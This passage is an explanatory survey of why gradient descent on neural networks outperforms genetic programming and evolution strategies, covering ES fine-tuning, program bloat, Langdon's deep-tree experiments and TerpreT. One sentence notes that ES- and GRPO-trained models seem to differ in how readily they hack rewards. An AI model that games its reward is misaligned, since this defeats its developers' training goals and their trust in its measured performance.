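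The standard example is parity, where the target is whether an odd number of ones appears among certain hidden positions in a string of bits. Any wrong guess, whether it has one wrong position or all of them wrong, agrees with the target on exactly half of all strings. Wrong guesses therefore all get the same fitness score, and selection can't guide the search until some mutant happens to be exactly right. An algorithm that can look at individual labelled strings finds the positions easily by solving a set of linear equations.

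Gradients help little with parity. The gradient of the average loss is a list of averages over the data, and these are almost the same whichever hidden positions determine the parity. The factor of d is an advantage where the landscape slopes towards a solution, but on a flat landscape all d numbers in the gradient are close to zero.

### Evolving network weights, 1990 to 2017

Kitano ran one of the first systematic comparisons of GAs and backpropagation on neural networks. In the main test, a network had to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. An 8-3-8 network has eight inputs, three middle units and eight outputs. Kitano measured how much work a GA and quickprop, a fast variant of backpropagation, needed to bring the error down to 10% of its maximum.

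| Network | Numbers to train | GA evaluations | Equivalent backpropagation cycles | Quickprop cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2 | 14 | 133 | 67 | 8.8 |
| 3-2-3 | 20 | 2,950 | 1,475 | 9.2 |
| 4-2-4 | 26 | 3,800 | 1,900 | 9.6 |
| 8-3-8 | 67 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 9.7 |
| 10-5-10 | 125 | 1,150 | 575 | 2.4 |
| 16-4-16 | 164 | 1,950 | 975 | 7.2 |

The fourth column follows Kitano in counting one evaluation as half a cycle. On that basis, the GA did about 8 times as much work as quickprop on the smallest network and 135 to 240 times as much on the others. The ratio doesn't grow steadily with the number of weights, so the table can't confirm a factor of d.

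This comparison also doesn't isolate the difference between scores and gradients, because the GA used crossover. Kitano points out that the effect of one weight depends on the others, so combining good parts of two networks often fails to make a better one. An earlier paper by Montana and Davis had reported that a GA trained networks faster than backpropagation, but Kitano found that the paper omitted details needed to repeat the experiment.

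Interest in ES revived in 2017, when Salimans and colleagues showed that it could train deep networks on video games and control tasks about as well as reinforcement learning did. ES was also appealing because it requires little communication between processors. Each processor can regenerate the others' random perturbations from a short seed, so they only need to exchange scores, while parallel backpropagation has to move whole gradients between machines. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* gives 1,440 as the largest population that Salimans and colleagues used, but Qiu and colleagues write that ES studies of this period used populations of 10,000 or more.

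Reinforcement learning was a favourable test for ES. The reward comes from a game or simulator that the training algorithm usually can't differentiate, so the standard methods also have to estimate their gradient by trial and error. Uber AI Labs made this point in 2017 when it announced the results of Such and colleagues, who worked there. ES was competing with another noisy estimate rather than the exact gradient that backpropagation supplies when the right answers are known.

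The GA of Such and colleagues didn't estimate a gradient at all. Its four-million-parameter networks played Atari games about as well overall as networks trained by ES and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In Frostbite, the GA scored 10,500, while the other three methods each scored less than 1,000.

But Uber AI Labs also reported that pure random search substantially outperformed the same three methods on some games, including Frostbite, though it never beat the GA. If a randomly generated network can play a game well, good networks for that game can't be very rare, so the network's four million parameters are a poor measure of how hard the search was.

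In a companion study, Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley tested ES on recognizing handwritten digits, a task where exact gradients are available. With enough computation, ES reached 99% accuracy. The network had around three million parameters, so an estimate from 10,000 perturbations would have a cosine of only about 0.06 with the true gradient. A rough direction can evidently be good enough on an easy task if the search can take many steps.

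The same laboratory evolved networks more than a hundred layers deep, but it had to use derivatives to do so. It calculated how sensitive a network's outputs were to each weight and made smaller mutations to the most sensitive weights.

### Pretraining a language model without gradients

The largest test of ES as a replacement for backpropagation from the start of training comes from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, which introduced a method called EGGROLL. The first problem was that ordinary ES is slow. It gives every member of the population its own random change to every weight, so the graphics processor (GPU) spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory. To stay busy, a modern GPU needs to perform about 300 operations for each byte it moves, but ordinary ES performs fewer than one if every input gets its own random change.

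To perturb an m × n table of weights, EGGROLL draws a list of m random numbers and a list of n, then changes each weight by the product of one number from each list. This reduces storage from mn numbers to m + n. The population can also share the main calculation, which uses the unperturbed weights, and each member then adds a correction that takes little compute. EGGROLL made training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster.

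Kaya and Hashemi found that such simple perturbations hardly worsen the estimate. On a locally linear score, their extra sampling error for a 4,096 × 4,096 table is 0.098%. The sum of many simple perturbations can still change the weights in any direction.

The researchers used this method to pretrain a small language model to predict text one character at a time. The model was a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. It used only 8-bit whole numbers and had no activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps that normally separate a network's layers. Its nonlinearity came from rounding and clipping values to the 8-bit range. Backpropagation can't differentiate these operations directly, but ES can still train the network because it doesn't need derivatives.

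Each training step used 16 sequences of text, and the population ranged from 2 to 1,048,576. The best run reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better and uniform guessing among the 256 possible bytes would score 8. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, reached 3.58 when trained with backpropagation and SGD on the same amount of data per step. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer.

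This shows that ES can pretrain a language model, even though the theorems on dimension might suggest otherwise. It doesn't show that ES trains better than gradient descent, because the two networks had different architectures and number formats. The baseline also used plain SGD, while developers usually train Transformers with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. And 180 times the computing budget would have allowed a much larger Transformer. The researchers present this approach as a way to improve performance with extra computation when data are scarce.

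The size of the model matters too. Its published architecture implies about 4.9 million parameters, roughly as many as the Atari networks of Such and colleagues. The population was made up of mirrored pairs, so the largest one tested 524,288 directions per step, for which the formula gives a cosine of about 0.3. The real figure was probably lower, because this version of the method recorded only which member of each pair did better. A population of two would have a cosine of about 0.0005, and in the experiment it did far worse than the larger populations. These results fit the formula well, since pretraining a few million parameters from scratch took something like a million evaluations per step.

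*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* also proves that the average ES update converges to the true gradient as the number of parameters d grows, if σ shrinks faster than d^(−1/2) and the score is smooth close to θ. The score may jump elsewhere. A random perturbation has a length of about σ√d, so with a fixed σ the perturbations reach farther from θ as the network grows. When σ shrinks faster than d^(−1/2), they stay closer to θ instead, and the score is more nearly linear over that smaller region. If σ shrinks at exactly the rate d^(−1/2), the score's higher-order curvature still distorts the update. If σ shrinks more slowly, the distortion can grow without limit even for some smooth functions.

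The theorem describes the update that an infinite population would produce. A real population adds sampling error, so ES can satisfy the theorem and still take steps with a cosine of 0.00007. EGGROLL's similar guarantee also requires the limit of very large networks. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function on which EGGROLL's average update, at a finite perturbation size, moves the weights away from a maximum it should reach. The average update is exactly right on quadratic functions, so the problem arises only when the landscape departs from a quadratic within the range of the perturbations.

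### Why thirty perturbations can be enough

The formula fits fine-tuning much less well. Qiu and colleagues used ES with 30 perturbations per step to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. This would have been impossible if ES needed billions of evaluations to make progress on a model of that size.

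Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the score of a pretrained model curves noticeably along a small set of directions and is almost flat along all the others, and that this set doesn't grow in proportion to the model. If the loss depends on only k of the d directions, a random step along the others does no harm, and k replaces d in the bowl calculation. With k = 100, chosen purely for illustration, 30 perturbations give an effective cosine of 0.48. The cosine with the full gradient is still 0.00007, but nearly all of the error lies in directions that don't affect the score.

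Dailey and colleagues reach the same condition by calculating the expected improvement from one ES step, which is a gain from movement along the gradient minus a penalty for random movement. The penalty is proportional to the total curvature, summed over all directions, and inversely proportional to N. If most directions are flat, the sum stays small however many parameters there are. Adding perturbations helps only until the penalty becomes negligible. In their fine-tuning runs, the improvement per step levelled off at a population of about 30.

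*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that common pretrained models have a low "intrinsic dimension", meaning that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can work as well as adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters.

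Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model separately with evolution strategies (ES) and with GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method that compares answers within a group. After training on Countdown, the two models had similar accuracy, 75.1% for ES and 74.5% for GRPO. But ES had moved the weights 87 times as far, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's.

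Nearly all of this movement was a random walk. If every step went in a random direction, the squared distance after T steps would be α²dT/N. With the study's settings of α = 0.00075, N = 30 and T = 100, the predicted distance is 87, and the measured distance was 87.28. After 400 steps over four tasks, the predicted distance is 173, and the measured distance was 173.00. Movement this large would have ruined the model's accuracy on Countdown if most directions affected it. The movement can still affect other abilities, and models trained with ES and GRPO also seem to differ in how much they forget and how readily they hack rewards.

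The idea that only a few directions matter is still a hypothesis. Liang and colleagues inferred the curvature of their models, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, from how easily they could find improvements by random perturbation, rather than measuring it directly. The random walk shows that most directions are harmless over the distance the weights travelled, but it does not show how many matter. The hypothesis also does not extend to training from scratch, where EGGROLL needed a huge population for a tiny model. When the same method fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, a population of 2,048 was enough to match published results from reinforcement learning. This contrast suggests that gradient-based pretraining had already done the part of the search that fitness scores guide poorly.

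Even in fine-tuning, ES depends on a step that GP lacks. It subtracts the average score of the perturbed models from each model's score and uses the differences to update the parent. Dailey and colleagues compared each perturbed model with its parent. On a linear landscape, about half of the perturbations would beat the parent. In their runs, the share fell to zero partway through training and stayed near it, yet the parent kept improving. This happens because random perturbations in so many dimensions all have almost exactly the same length. Moving that far lowers every score by a similar amount, and the remaining differences between the scores still reflect the slope.

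A method that keeps only improvements would have kept none of these candidates. Dailey and colleagues also tried following the single best perturbation in each batch of 30, after shrinking it to the size of a normal ES step. This worked, though less well than combining all 30. Both procedures take a much smaller step than the perturbations they test. GP can't make a tenth of a subtree swap, so when every available edit makes a program worse, it has no smaller step to try.

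## Why do most changes to a large evolved program have no effect?

The effect of an edit to a program tree is hard to predict. Changing one symbol in a small program can ruin the result, while replacing a whole subtree in a large evolved program usually doesn't change the result at all. Neither outcome provides information that a score-based search could use to improve the program.

### Small edits, unpredictable effects

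The earlier example run ended with the program 1 + ((x + 1) × x), which matches all five measurements. Changing its first + to × raises the total error from 0 to 5, changing its second + to − raises it to 6, and changing its × to ÷ raises it to 4. No edit can change a + only partway into a ×. In an ordinary neural network, by contrast, a small enough change to a weight always makes only a small change to the output.

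A representation has high locality if candidates one edit apart behave alike. Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues (2011) build on earlier work by Rothlauf in *Defining Locality as a Problem Difficulty Measure in Genetic Programming*. They explain that when locality is low, a candidate's score does little to predict its neighbours' scores, so search on a problem that should be easy starts to resemble random search.

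Locality can be low even when most edits have little or no effect. Galván-López and colleagues generated 1.25 million random programs for each of six kinds of mutation and compared each program's score before and after one mutation. On the problems with whole-number scores, many mutations left the score unchanged, whichever set of operations the programs used. One of these problems was to steer a simulated ant along a trail of 89 food pellets. One mutation could change the score by up to 89, but large changes were rare.

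*Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) found a similar mixture in programs written as lists of instructions. Of a million sampled mutations, 73.8% had no effect on what the program computed. Most of the others had small effects, but a substantial number changed four or even eight bits of the output. The size of an edit does not predict which of these effects it will have.

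### Code that does nothing

Evolved programs also tend to grow without getting better, which GP researchers call bloat. Selection seems to drive this growth. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Walter Tackett found in 1994 that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection, and that they didn't bloat when the search ignored fitness.

One explanation is that useless code makes a random edit less likely to hit useful code. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces this idea through Tackett to Andrew Singleton. If a tree has 40 nodes and 20 of them do useful work, a random crossover point falls in working code half the time. If the tree has 2,000 nodes and the same 20 work, this happens 1% of the time. Most changes to working code do harm, so the larger tree's children more often score as well as their parent.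 Programs padded with dead code, known as introns, therefore leave more successful descendants.

*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) reports a direct test of this explanation, using programs that competed for limited computing capacity. A very short program dominated at first, but after 20,000 generations increasingly long versions of it took over. In that run, each program could mutate at most once, so extra code lowered the risk to the working instructions. When every instruction had its own chance of mutating, extra length no longer reduced that risk, and the longer programs had no advantage.

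Other causes probably contribute. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) describes one in which dead code tends to collect in small subtrees near the bottom of a tree. Crossover can remove one of these subtrees without harm and put an average-sized one in its place, so the surviving children are larger on average.

Dead code can help the search by protecting working code from harmful edits. In *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1995) added segments that did nothing and found that this could improve both fitness and performance on new data. But as the share of dead code rises, a growing share of the search's trials test edits that can't make any difference.

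### Does crossover combine useful parts?

The usual justification for crossover is that it joins good pieces from different parents. John Holland worked out the theory behind this idea in 1975 for strings of bits. A schema is a pattern such as 1\*\*0\*, which matches every five-bit string with a 1 in first place and a 0 in fourth. Its order o is the number of fixed positions, here two, and its defining length d is the distance between the first and last of them, here three. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, states Holland's schema theorem in this form:

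E[m(t + 1)] ≥ m(t) · (f / f̄) · (1 − p_c · d/(ℓ − 1)) · (1 − p_m)^o

Here m(t) is the number of strings in generation t that match the schema, f is their average fitness, f̄ is the population's average fitness, and ℓ is the string length. The probability of crossover is p_c, and the probability of mutating any one bit is p_m.

In one example, a population of 11-bit strings contains ten that match a schema with two fixed positions, and these ten are 20% fitter than average. With p_c = 0.7 and p_m = 0.01, the theorem guarantees an average of at least 10.9 matching strings in the next generation if the two positions are adjacent. If they are at opposite ends of the string, it guarantees only 3.5, because any crossover could separate them. Short, simple patterns with above-average fitness, which Holland's followers call building blocks, therefore tend to spread.

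The building-block hypothesis is the further claim that good genetic algorithms combine these blocks into better solutions. White points out that the theorem doesn't directly support this, because it accounts for crossover breaking patterns up but has no term for crossover combining two good ones.

Early experiments with crossover were discouraging. Sudholt (2014), in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, recounts how Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed "royal road" problems to show crossover at its best. Each block of bits added to the score only when all its bits were 1, so crossover could in principle combine finished blocks from different parents. The same researchers later concluded that simple hill climbing, which keeps changing a single string and rejects any change that lowers the score, did better than a genetic algorithm.

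Sudholt proved that crossover does help on an even simpler problem, where the score is the number of 1s in a string of n bits. With mutation alone, even the best method needs about e·n·ln n evaluations. Adding crossover at least halves this, under mild conditions on the population size. The gain comes from mutations that turn one 0 into a 1 and one 1 into a 0, which leave the score unchanged. If the population keeps both the old string and the new one, a child that takes each bit at random from either parent has a one-in-four chance of getting a 1 at both positions where the parents differ.

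That proof relies on each position in a bit string, such as the seventh bit, playing the same role in both parents. Program trees lack this property because what a subtree contributes depends on the code around it. In the earlier example, x + 1 was useful only because it landed inside a multiplication by x.

Angeline (1997), in *Subtree Crossover*, tested whether the second parent matters by replacing it with a randomly generated tree, a procedure called "headless chicken crossover". Two versions of the procedure did as well as normal crossover or better. If crossover worked by combining good parts that evolution had already found, the random trees should have made the results clearly worse. Angeline concluded that subtree crossover is best understood as a large mutation that takes its material from the population.

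Angeline kept the other settings fixed, which could have favoured one operator over the other. So White and Poulding (2009), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming*, tuned a crossover-only and a mutation-only version of GP separately for each of six standard problems. They ran each tuned version 500 times per problem with the same number of fitness evaluations. Crossover was clearly better on two problems and made little difference on the other four.

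One of the two exceptions was large. On the 11-bit multiplexer, where three bits select which of eight others to output, a crossover run beat a mutation run about 94% of the time, counting ties as half. Johnson (2009), in *Genetic Programming Crossover*, also found tentative evidence from 70 GP runs that successful crossovers combine useful parts of both parents. Crossover can evidently assemble building blocks on some problems, but too unreliably to be the general method for building large programs that GP's early advocates hoped for.

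### How a change disappears on its way to the output

William Langdon's explanation for the edits that do nothing starts with the information lost in single operations. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (2022), he observes that adding two 32-bit numbers takes in up to 64 bits of information and returns at most 32. If the answer is 8, we can't tell whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. Every step of a computation loses information in this way, except for special reversible operations.

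In a program tree, each node passes its result to the node above it, and the root returns the program's output. A subtree affects the rest of the program only through the value it returns. An edit that changes this value affects the output only if it also changes the result of every operation on the path to the root. If one of those operations returns the same result as before, so does every operation above it, and the score stays the same.

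The odds that a change affects the program's output fall exponentially with its depth in the program tree. If a fraction s of disturbances survives each level, then sᵏ survives k levels. Selection can't favour or reject an edit that doesn't change the score, so evolution in the deep parts of a tree becomes a random walk.

To measure the effect, Langdon evolved programs that generate the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Each program was scored by its total error on the first 20 numbers. The programs could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, a few small constants and SRF, a lookup function that returns the program's own answer to an earlier test, or a default value if the requested test doesn't exist.

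Langdon ran ten populations of 50,000 trees for 1,000 generations with no limit on tree size, then took one highly evolved tree from each. The ten trees had 487,186 nodes altogether. For each node and each of the 20 tests, Langdon replaced the value the node returned with a random 32-bit integer and checked the program's output. Of these 9,743,720 injected errors, 99.7% left the output unchanged. Adding 1 to each value instead gave almost the same result.

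Five of the ten trees show the range. The last column multiplies the published percentages by the number of nodes.

| Nodes | Depth | Remaining error | Nodes where a random value changed any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 | 33 | 0 | 7.5% (about 58) |
| 23,289 | 220 | 184 | 3.1% (about 711) |
| 51,697 | 626 | 0 | 0.056% (about 29) |
| 77,479 | 454 | 632 | 0.26% (about 198) |
| 131,159 | 449 | 130 | 0.12% (about 159) |

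The fraction of disturbances that reached the root fell with depth, at a rate between e^(−depth/3) and e^(−depth/5) depending on the tree. At e^(−depth/4), near the middle of that range, a change 20 levels below the root reaches it about 0.7% of the time, and a change 100 levels down about once in 70 billion attempts. Each node has at most two branches, so the top nine levels hold at most 511 nodes, which is less than 1% of the tree with 51,697 nodes.

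The information argument implies that some changes must disappear, but not how quickly. In exact integer arithmetic, changing one input to an addition always changes the sum, as when 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 4 + 5 = 9. Langdon examined cases where the effect of adding 1 to a value disappeared at the same node on all 20 tests. About 20% of them stopped at a multiplication by zero, and the rest stopped at SRF, usually because it returned its default value both before and after the change. Changes could travel further with a different set of operations, so the measured rates are specific to this task and the operations used.

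The trees also came from very long runs, so bloat could account for some of their robustness. *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (Langdon, 2022) avoids this problem by using random rather than evolved polynomials, built from 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications. Changes deep inside them seldom affected fitness either, even with 1,501 test cases. Much of this robustness comes from rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven decimal digits, so adding 1 to 100 million returns 100 million.

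### Fragile near the output, robust below it

Edits that do too much and edits that do too little both cause problems for GP, but in different parts of the tree. Near the root, an edit's effect passes through only a few operations before it reaches the output, so the edit often breaks something. Further down, most edits have no effect. Small programs are fragile because almost all their code is near the root. As a program grows, a larger share of its code lies too deep to affect the output.

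In a large program, therefore, few edits change the output, and those that do more often do harm than good. The tree with 77,479 nodes still had an error of 632 to remove, but inserting random values changed any output at only about 198 of its nodes. A search that picks nodes evenly has to test about 390 edits to find one that can change the score. More computing power allows more trials, but if the extra generations also make the trees deeper, a smaller share of those trials will be informative.

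Size alone is thus a poor measure of what GP has achieved. *Evolving Open Complexity* (Langdon, 2021) describes runs of up to a million generations that produced trees with more than a billion nodes, the largest programs anyone had evolved. Fitness kept improving for at least 100,000 generations, but progress slowed dramatically as the trees became deeper.

### How deep networks kept their signals alive

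Deep neural networks once had a similar problem. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer, so if many of the factors are small, the derivatives for the early layers are close to zero. Many older networks passed each unit's input through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is at most 1/4. With weights of about 1, a chain of 20 such units shrinks the derivative at least a trillionfold. Sepp Hochreiter analysed these "vanishing gradients" in a 1991 thesis.

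Researchers overcame the problem largely by changing the network and keeping gradient descent. Three changes were especially important:

- The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope for positive inputs is 1, so it doesn't shrink the derivative there.
- Normalization rescales the values inside the network to a standard average and spread, which keeps units in the range where they respond to their inputs.
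- A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). The slope becomes 1 + F′(x), and a signal gets through even if F′(x) is close to zero.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) reported that a 56-layer network without residual connections fitted its training data worse than a 20-layer one, but that a 152-layer network with them trained successfully. The researchers doubted that vanishing gradients explained the plain network's failure, because it already used normalization and its gradients were a healthy size. Residual connections must therefore also help in some other way, perhaps because a layer with nothing useful to add can leave its input unchanged by setting F(x) to zero.

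Networks also had two advantages over trees from the start. First, a derivative that has shrunk a trillionfold still has a sign, and rescaling can often make it usable, whereas an edit that changes no test result leaves nothing to rescale. Second, a node in a tree has only one route to the output, so a single multiplication by zero can cut it off. In a fully connected network, a unit with three layers of 100 units between it and a single output has a million routes, and a ReLU that returns zero blocks only some of them.

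### Langdon's remedy for program trees

In the 2021 paper, Langdon also proposes shortening the routes in evolved programs by replacing one deep tree with many shallow programs side by side, like the air spaces of a lung. Gaps between the programs would carry inputs and outputs quickly to and from the environment that determines fitness, perhaps through shared memory, with little processing on the way. An illustration in the paper shows 1,300 small programs arranged like this, with an average height of about nine levels.

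Langdon warns that just moving the edits closer to the root of an ordinary tree would leave a thin layer of evolving code on top of a large mass that can no longer adapt. The aim is for most of the code to be close to a point where a test can detect changes.

It is still unclear how close to the environment a change must be to have an effect. The 2021 proposal puts most mutation sites within 10 to 100 levels of the environment. At the rate of e^(−depth/4), about 8% of changes would survive ten levels, but almost none would survive 100. After the Fibonacci experiment, Langdon concluded that most individual edits have no visible effect beyond five to seven levels of nesting.

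The proposal also leaves open how the other programs should adapt when one is edited. If 1,300 programs contribute to one score, a change in the score shows only that an edit mattered. Langdon offers the design as a research direction and doesn't report evolving a large, useful program with it.

### The shape of a network's loss landscape

Even when every edit has a measurable effect, a search can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse. Researchers once feared that local minima would trap gradient descent in large networks. Overparameterization, which means having many more parameters than the data require, makes this less likely, and the two-weight network from the previous section shows why.

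That network predicted 2w₁w₂ where the right answer was 5, so its squared error is (2w₁w₂ − 5)². A model with a single weight would have only one solution, 2.5. With two weights, any pair whose product is 2.5 gives zero error. These solutions form curves, so the weights can move from (1, 2.5) to (2.5, 1) with no error along the way.

The point w₁ = w₂ = 0 is a saddle point, where both derivatives are zero but the error falls in some directions and rises in others. The error there is 25. Moving to (0.1, 0.1) lowers it to about 24.8, while moving to (0.1, −0.1) raises it to about 25.2. Gradient descent can slow down near a saddle point, but a small random push is usually enough to get it moving again.

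Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues argued in *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization* (2014) that large networks have far more saddle points than poor local minima. A minimum has to curve upwards in every direction. If each of 100 directions were independently and equally likely to curve up or down, all 100 would curve upwards about once in 10³⁰ cases. Real curvatures are not independent, so this is an intuition rather than a proof.

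Extra parameters can also connect solutions that would otherwise be separate. In the two-weight network, a solution with two positive weights can't turn into one with two negative weights without passing through a point where the error is 25. If we add a second pair of weights, so that the prediction is (w₁w₂ + w₃w₄)x, then w₃ and w₄ can adjust to keep the error at zero while w₁ and w₂ shrink to zero, change sign and grow again. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues found similar low-error paths between separately trained image classifiers in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018).

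Program space has large connected regions of equally good candidates too, since so many edits are neutral. One difference is that widening a network's layers adds parameters without moving any of them further from the output, while an unrestricted program tree gets deeper as it grows. By the formula Langdon uses, a random tree with 23,289 nodes has an expected depth of 383, and one with 86,035 nodes has an expected depth of 735. Most of the added code is therefore so deep that editing it has almost no chance of changing the score.

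## Was the search method or the representation the cause?

GP and deep learning differ in both optimizer and representation, so a direct comparison is less informative than cases that combine the optimizer of one with the representation of the other. Researchers have used gradient descent to search for programs and evolution to search for network weights.

### Gradient descent on programs

Gradient descent can search for programs if each discrete choice is replaced with probabilities over the options. Suppose a gate in a logic circuit could be AND or OR, and the search gives AND a probability of 0.7 and OR a probability of 0.3. For the inputs 1 and 0, AND returns 0 and OR returns 1, so the gate returns 1 with probability 0.3. If the right answer is 1, gradient descent raises the probability of OR. Later gates take these probabilities as inputs, so backpropagation can run through the whole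 program. At the end, the search keeps the most probable option for each choice, which ideally leaves ordinary source code.

*TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) used this method to compare gradient descent with three established solvers on 12 small programming tasks. The first, integer linear programming, treats a task as linear constraints on whole numbers. The second, an SMT solver, turns the task into a logical formula and looks for values that make the formula true. The third, Sketch, fills the gaps in a partly written program. Each solver had one run of up to four hours per task. On most tasks gradient descent had 2,400 runs, with 20 random starts for each of 120 settings.

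The tasks covered four kinds of program: rules for a Turing machine (a simple tape-reading machine), logic circuits, "basic blocks" that each run one instruction and then choose the next block, and assembly code, which resembles a processor's instructions.

| Kind of program | Tasks | Solved by gradient descent | Solved by linear programming | Solved by SMT | Solved by Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
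| Turing machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logic circuit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Basic blocks | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Assembly | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The table overstates how well gradient descent did, because a problem counts as solved if any run succeeded. One of its two basic-block solutions came from a single run out of 2,400. Gradient descent did worse on the circuits. The SMT solver found a full adder, which adds three bits, in 1.9 seconds, while gradient descent failed in all 2,400 runs. With five times as many steps, it succeeded three times.

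Gaunt and colleagues devised a puzzle to see why gradient descent got stuck, one that a person can solve at a glance. K bits are arranged in a ring. The first is 0, and each bit must equal the next, so all must be 0. Gradient descent gives each bit a probability p of being 1. Suppose a bit's left neighbour has settled at 0 and its right neighbour at 1. The bit matches the left one with probability 1 − p and the right one with probability p. At p = ½, any small change helps one match exactly as much as it harms the other, so the derivative is zero. A bit at ½ also contributes nothing to its neighbours' gradients, because it matches them half the time whatever their values. The search can therefore end with a block of bits wrongly set to 1 between two bits at ½.

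Gaunt and colleagues proved that the number of these dead ends grows exponentially with K. Plain gradient descent solved the ring from 53% of random starts with 8 bits, 14% with 16 bits and none with 32. Adding noise to the gradients and tuning the settings helped up to 64 bits, but no setting they tried worked at 128.

Gradient descent succeeded more often when it had more gates and wires than the circuit needed. With two of each, just enough to build a NAND gate, it succeeded from 36% of random starts. With three of each, it succeeded from 60%. Extra gates and wires also helped it find a full adder, although they usually slowed the other solvers down. Overparameterization has a similar effect in networks, where extra parameters provide more ways to reach a solution. So part of what makes gradient descent work on networks can be built into programs, but this makes the code longer and more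 redundant.

*TerpreT* didn't include GP, so its results can't show whether gradients beat evolution at finding programs. The winning solvers could also use more information than a fitness score. If an AND gate must return 1, for example, a solver can deduce that both its inputs must be 1. Like a derivative, that deduction carries information backwards through the program, but it doesn't require small steps.

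The experiments used tiny tasks and are ten years old, so they don't establish an upper limit on what gradients can do with programs. Gradient descent tunes the constants in an evolved formula well, as in GPZGD. It also trains the language models that now write long programs, but there it adjusts the weights of the network that writes the code.

### The four combinations

The other mixed case is evolution applied to neural networks. The GA and ES results show that this can work, though it takes a lot of computation when training starts from scratch.

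| Representation | Search by scores | Search by gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | GP: formulas, small designs and single functions | Half of 12 very small tasks in the test by Gaunt and colleagues |
| Network weights | GA and ES: millions of weights from scratch, billions after pretraining | Today's large AI systems |

The results suggest that gradient descent and neural networks depend on each other. Gradient descent had trouble with a full adder, and evolution can't train large networks from scratch with a reasonable amount of compute. Gradients are useful when small steps have graded effects and many routes lead to a good solution, as in neural networks. Researchers also chose and refined network designs, such as ReLUs and residual connections, because gradient descent could train them.

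This makes it hard to measure how much each cause contributed. The entries in the table also come from different tasks and computing budgets, and a weight in a network isn't comparable to a symbol in a program. The GA and ES results suggest that the representation makes a large difference even when the search sees only scores. But some of that difference may come from the tasks, since a partly skilled Atari player still scores points, while a half-finished sorting routine may score zero.

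Which representation is better also depends on the task. A program with a loop can handle a list of any length, while a recurrent network trained on short lists may fail on long ones. But Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) point out, in a shorter paper also called *TerpreT*, that nobody designed programming languages for classifying images, and that there is no reason to expect source code to generalize well on such a task.

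### From parameters to functions

A useful system has to work on new data as well as fit its training data, and the roles of optimizer and representation are harder to separate for generalization than for fitting. When a large network settles on a solution that generalizes, many researchers credit the inductive bias of SGD, while others think the network's design mostly determines this before training starts.

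The second view is based on the parameter-function map, which matches each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with that setting. Many settings can give the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve always return 0 and four always return 1. The other 11 each give a different function, such as AND or OR. No setting gives the function that returns 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

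Suppose two training examples require the unit to return 0 for (0, 0) and for (1, 1). Fourteen parameter settings fit, and 12 of them always return 0. Choosing at random among the four functions that fit the examples would give "always 0" a quarter of the time, but choosing at random among the 14 settings gives it six times out of seven, with no optimizer involved.

Algorithmic information theory offers a general reason why simple functions might get the larger share. If a monkey types random bits into a computer, it will type a particular 10-bit program about once in a thousand tries and a particular 30-bit program about once in a billion. Outputs that a short program can produce therefore turn up much more often than outputs that need a long one. An output's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a tendency to favour outputs with low complexity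 is called a simplicity bias.

This argument is suggestive at best, because neural networks are not produced by random typing, but experiments have found the bias toward simple functions in real networks. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with complexity, so a function chosen at random would almost certainly be complex. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that the networks' bias toward simple functions exactly counteracts this growth. Making the networks behave more chaotically weakened the bias and harmed generalization.

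### Is SGD close to a random choice?

If the map from parameters to functions mostly determines which functions training finds, SGD should find roughly the same functions as a random draw from all the networks that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*

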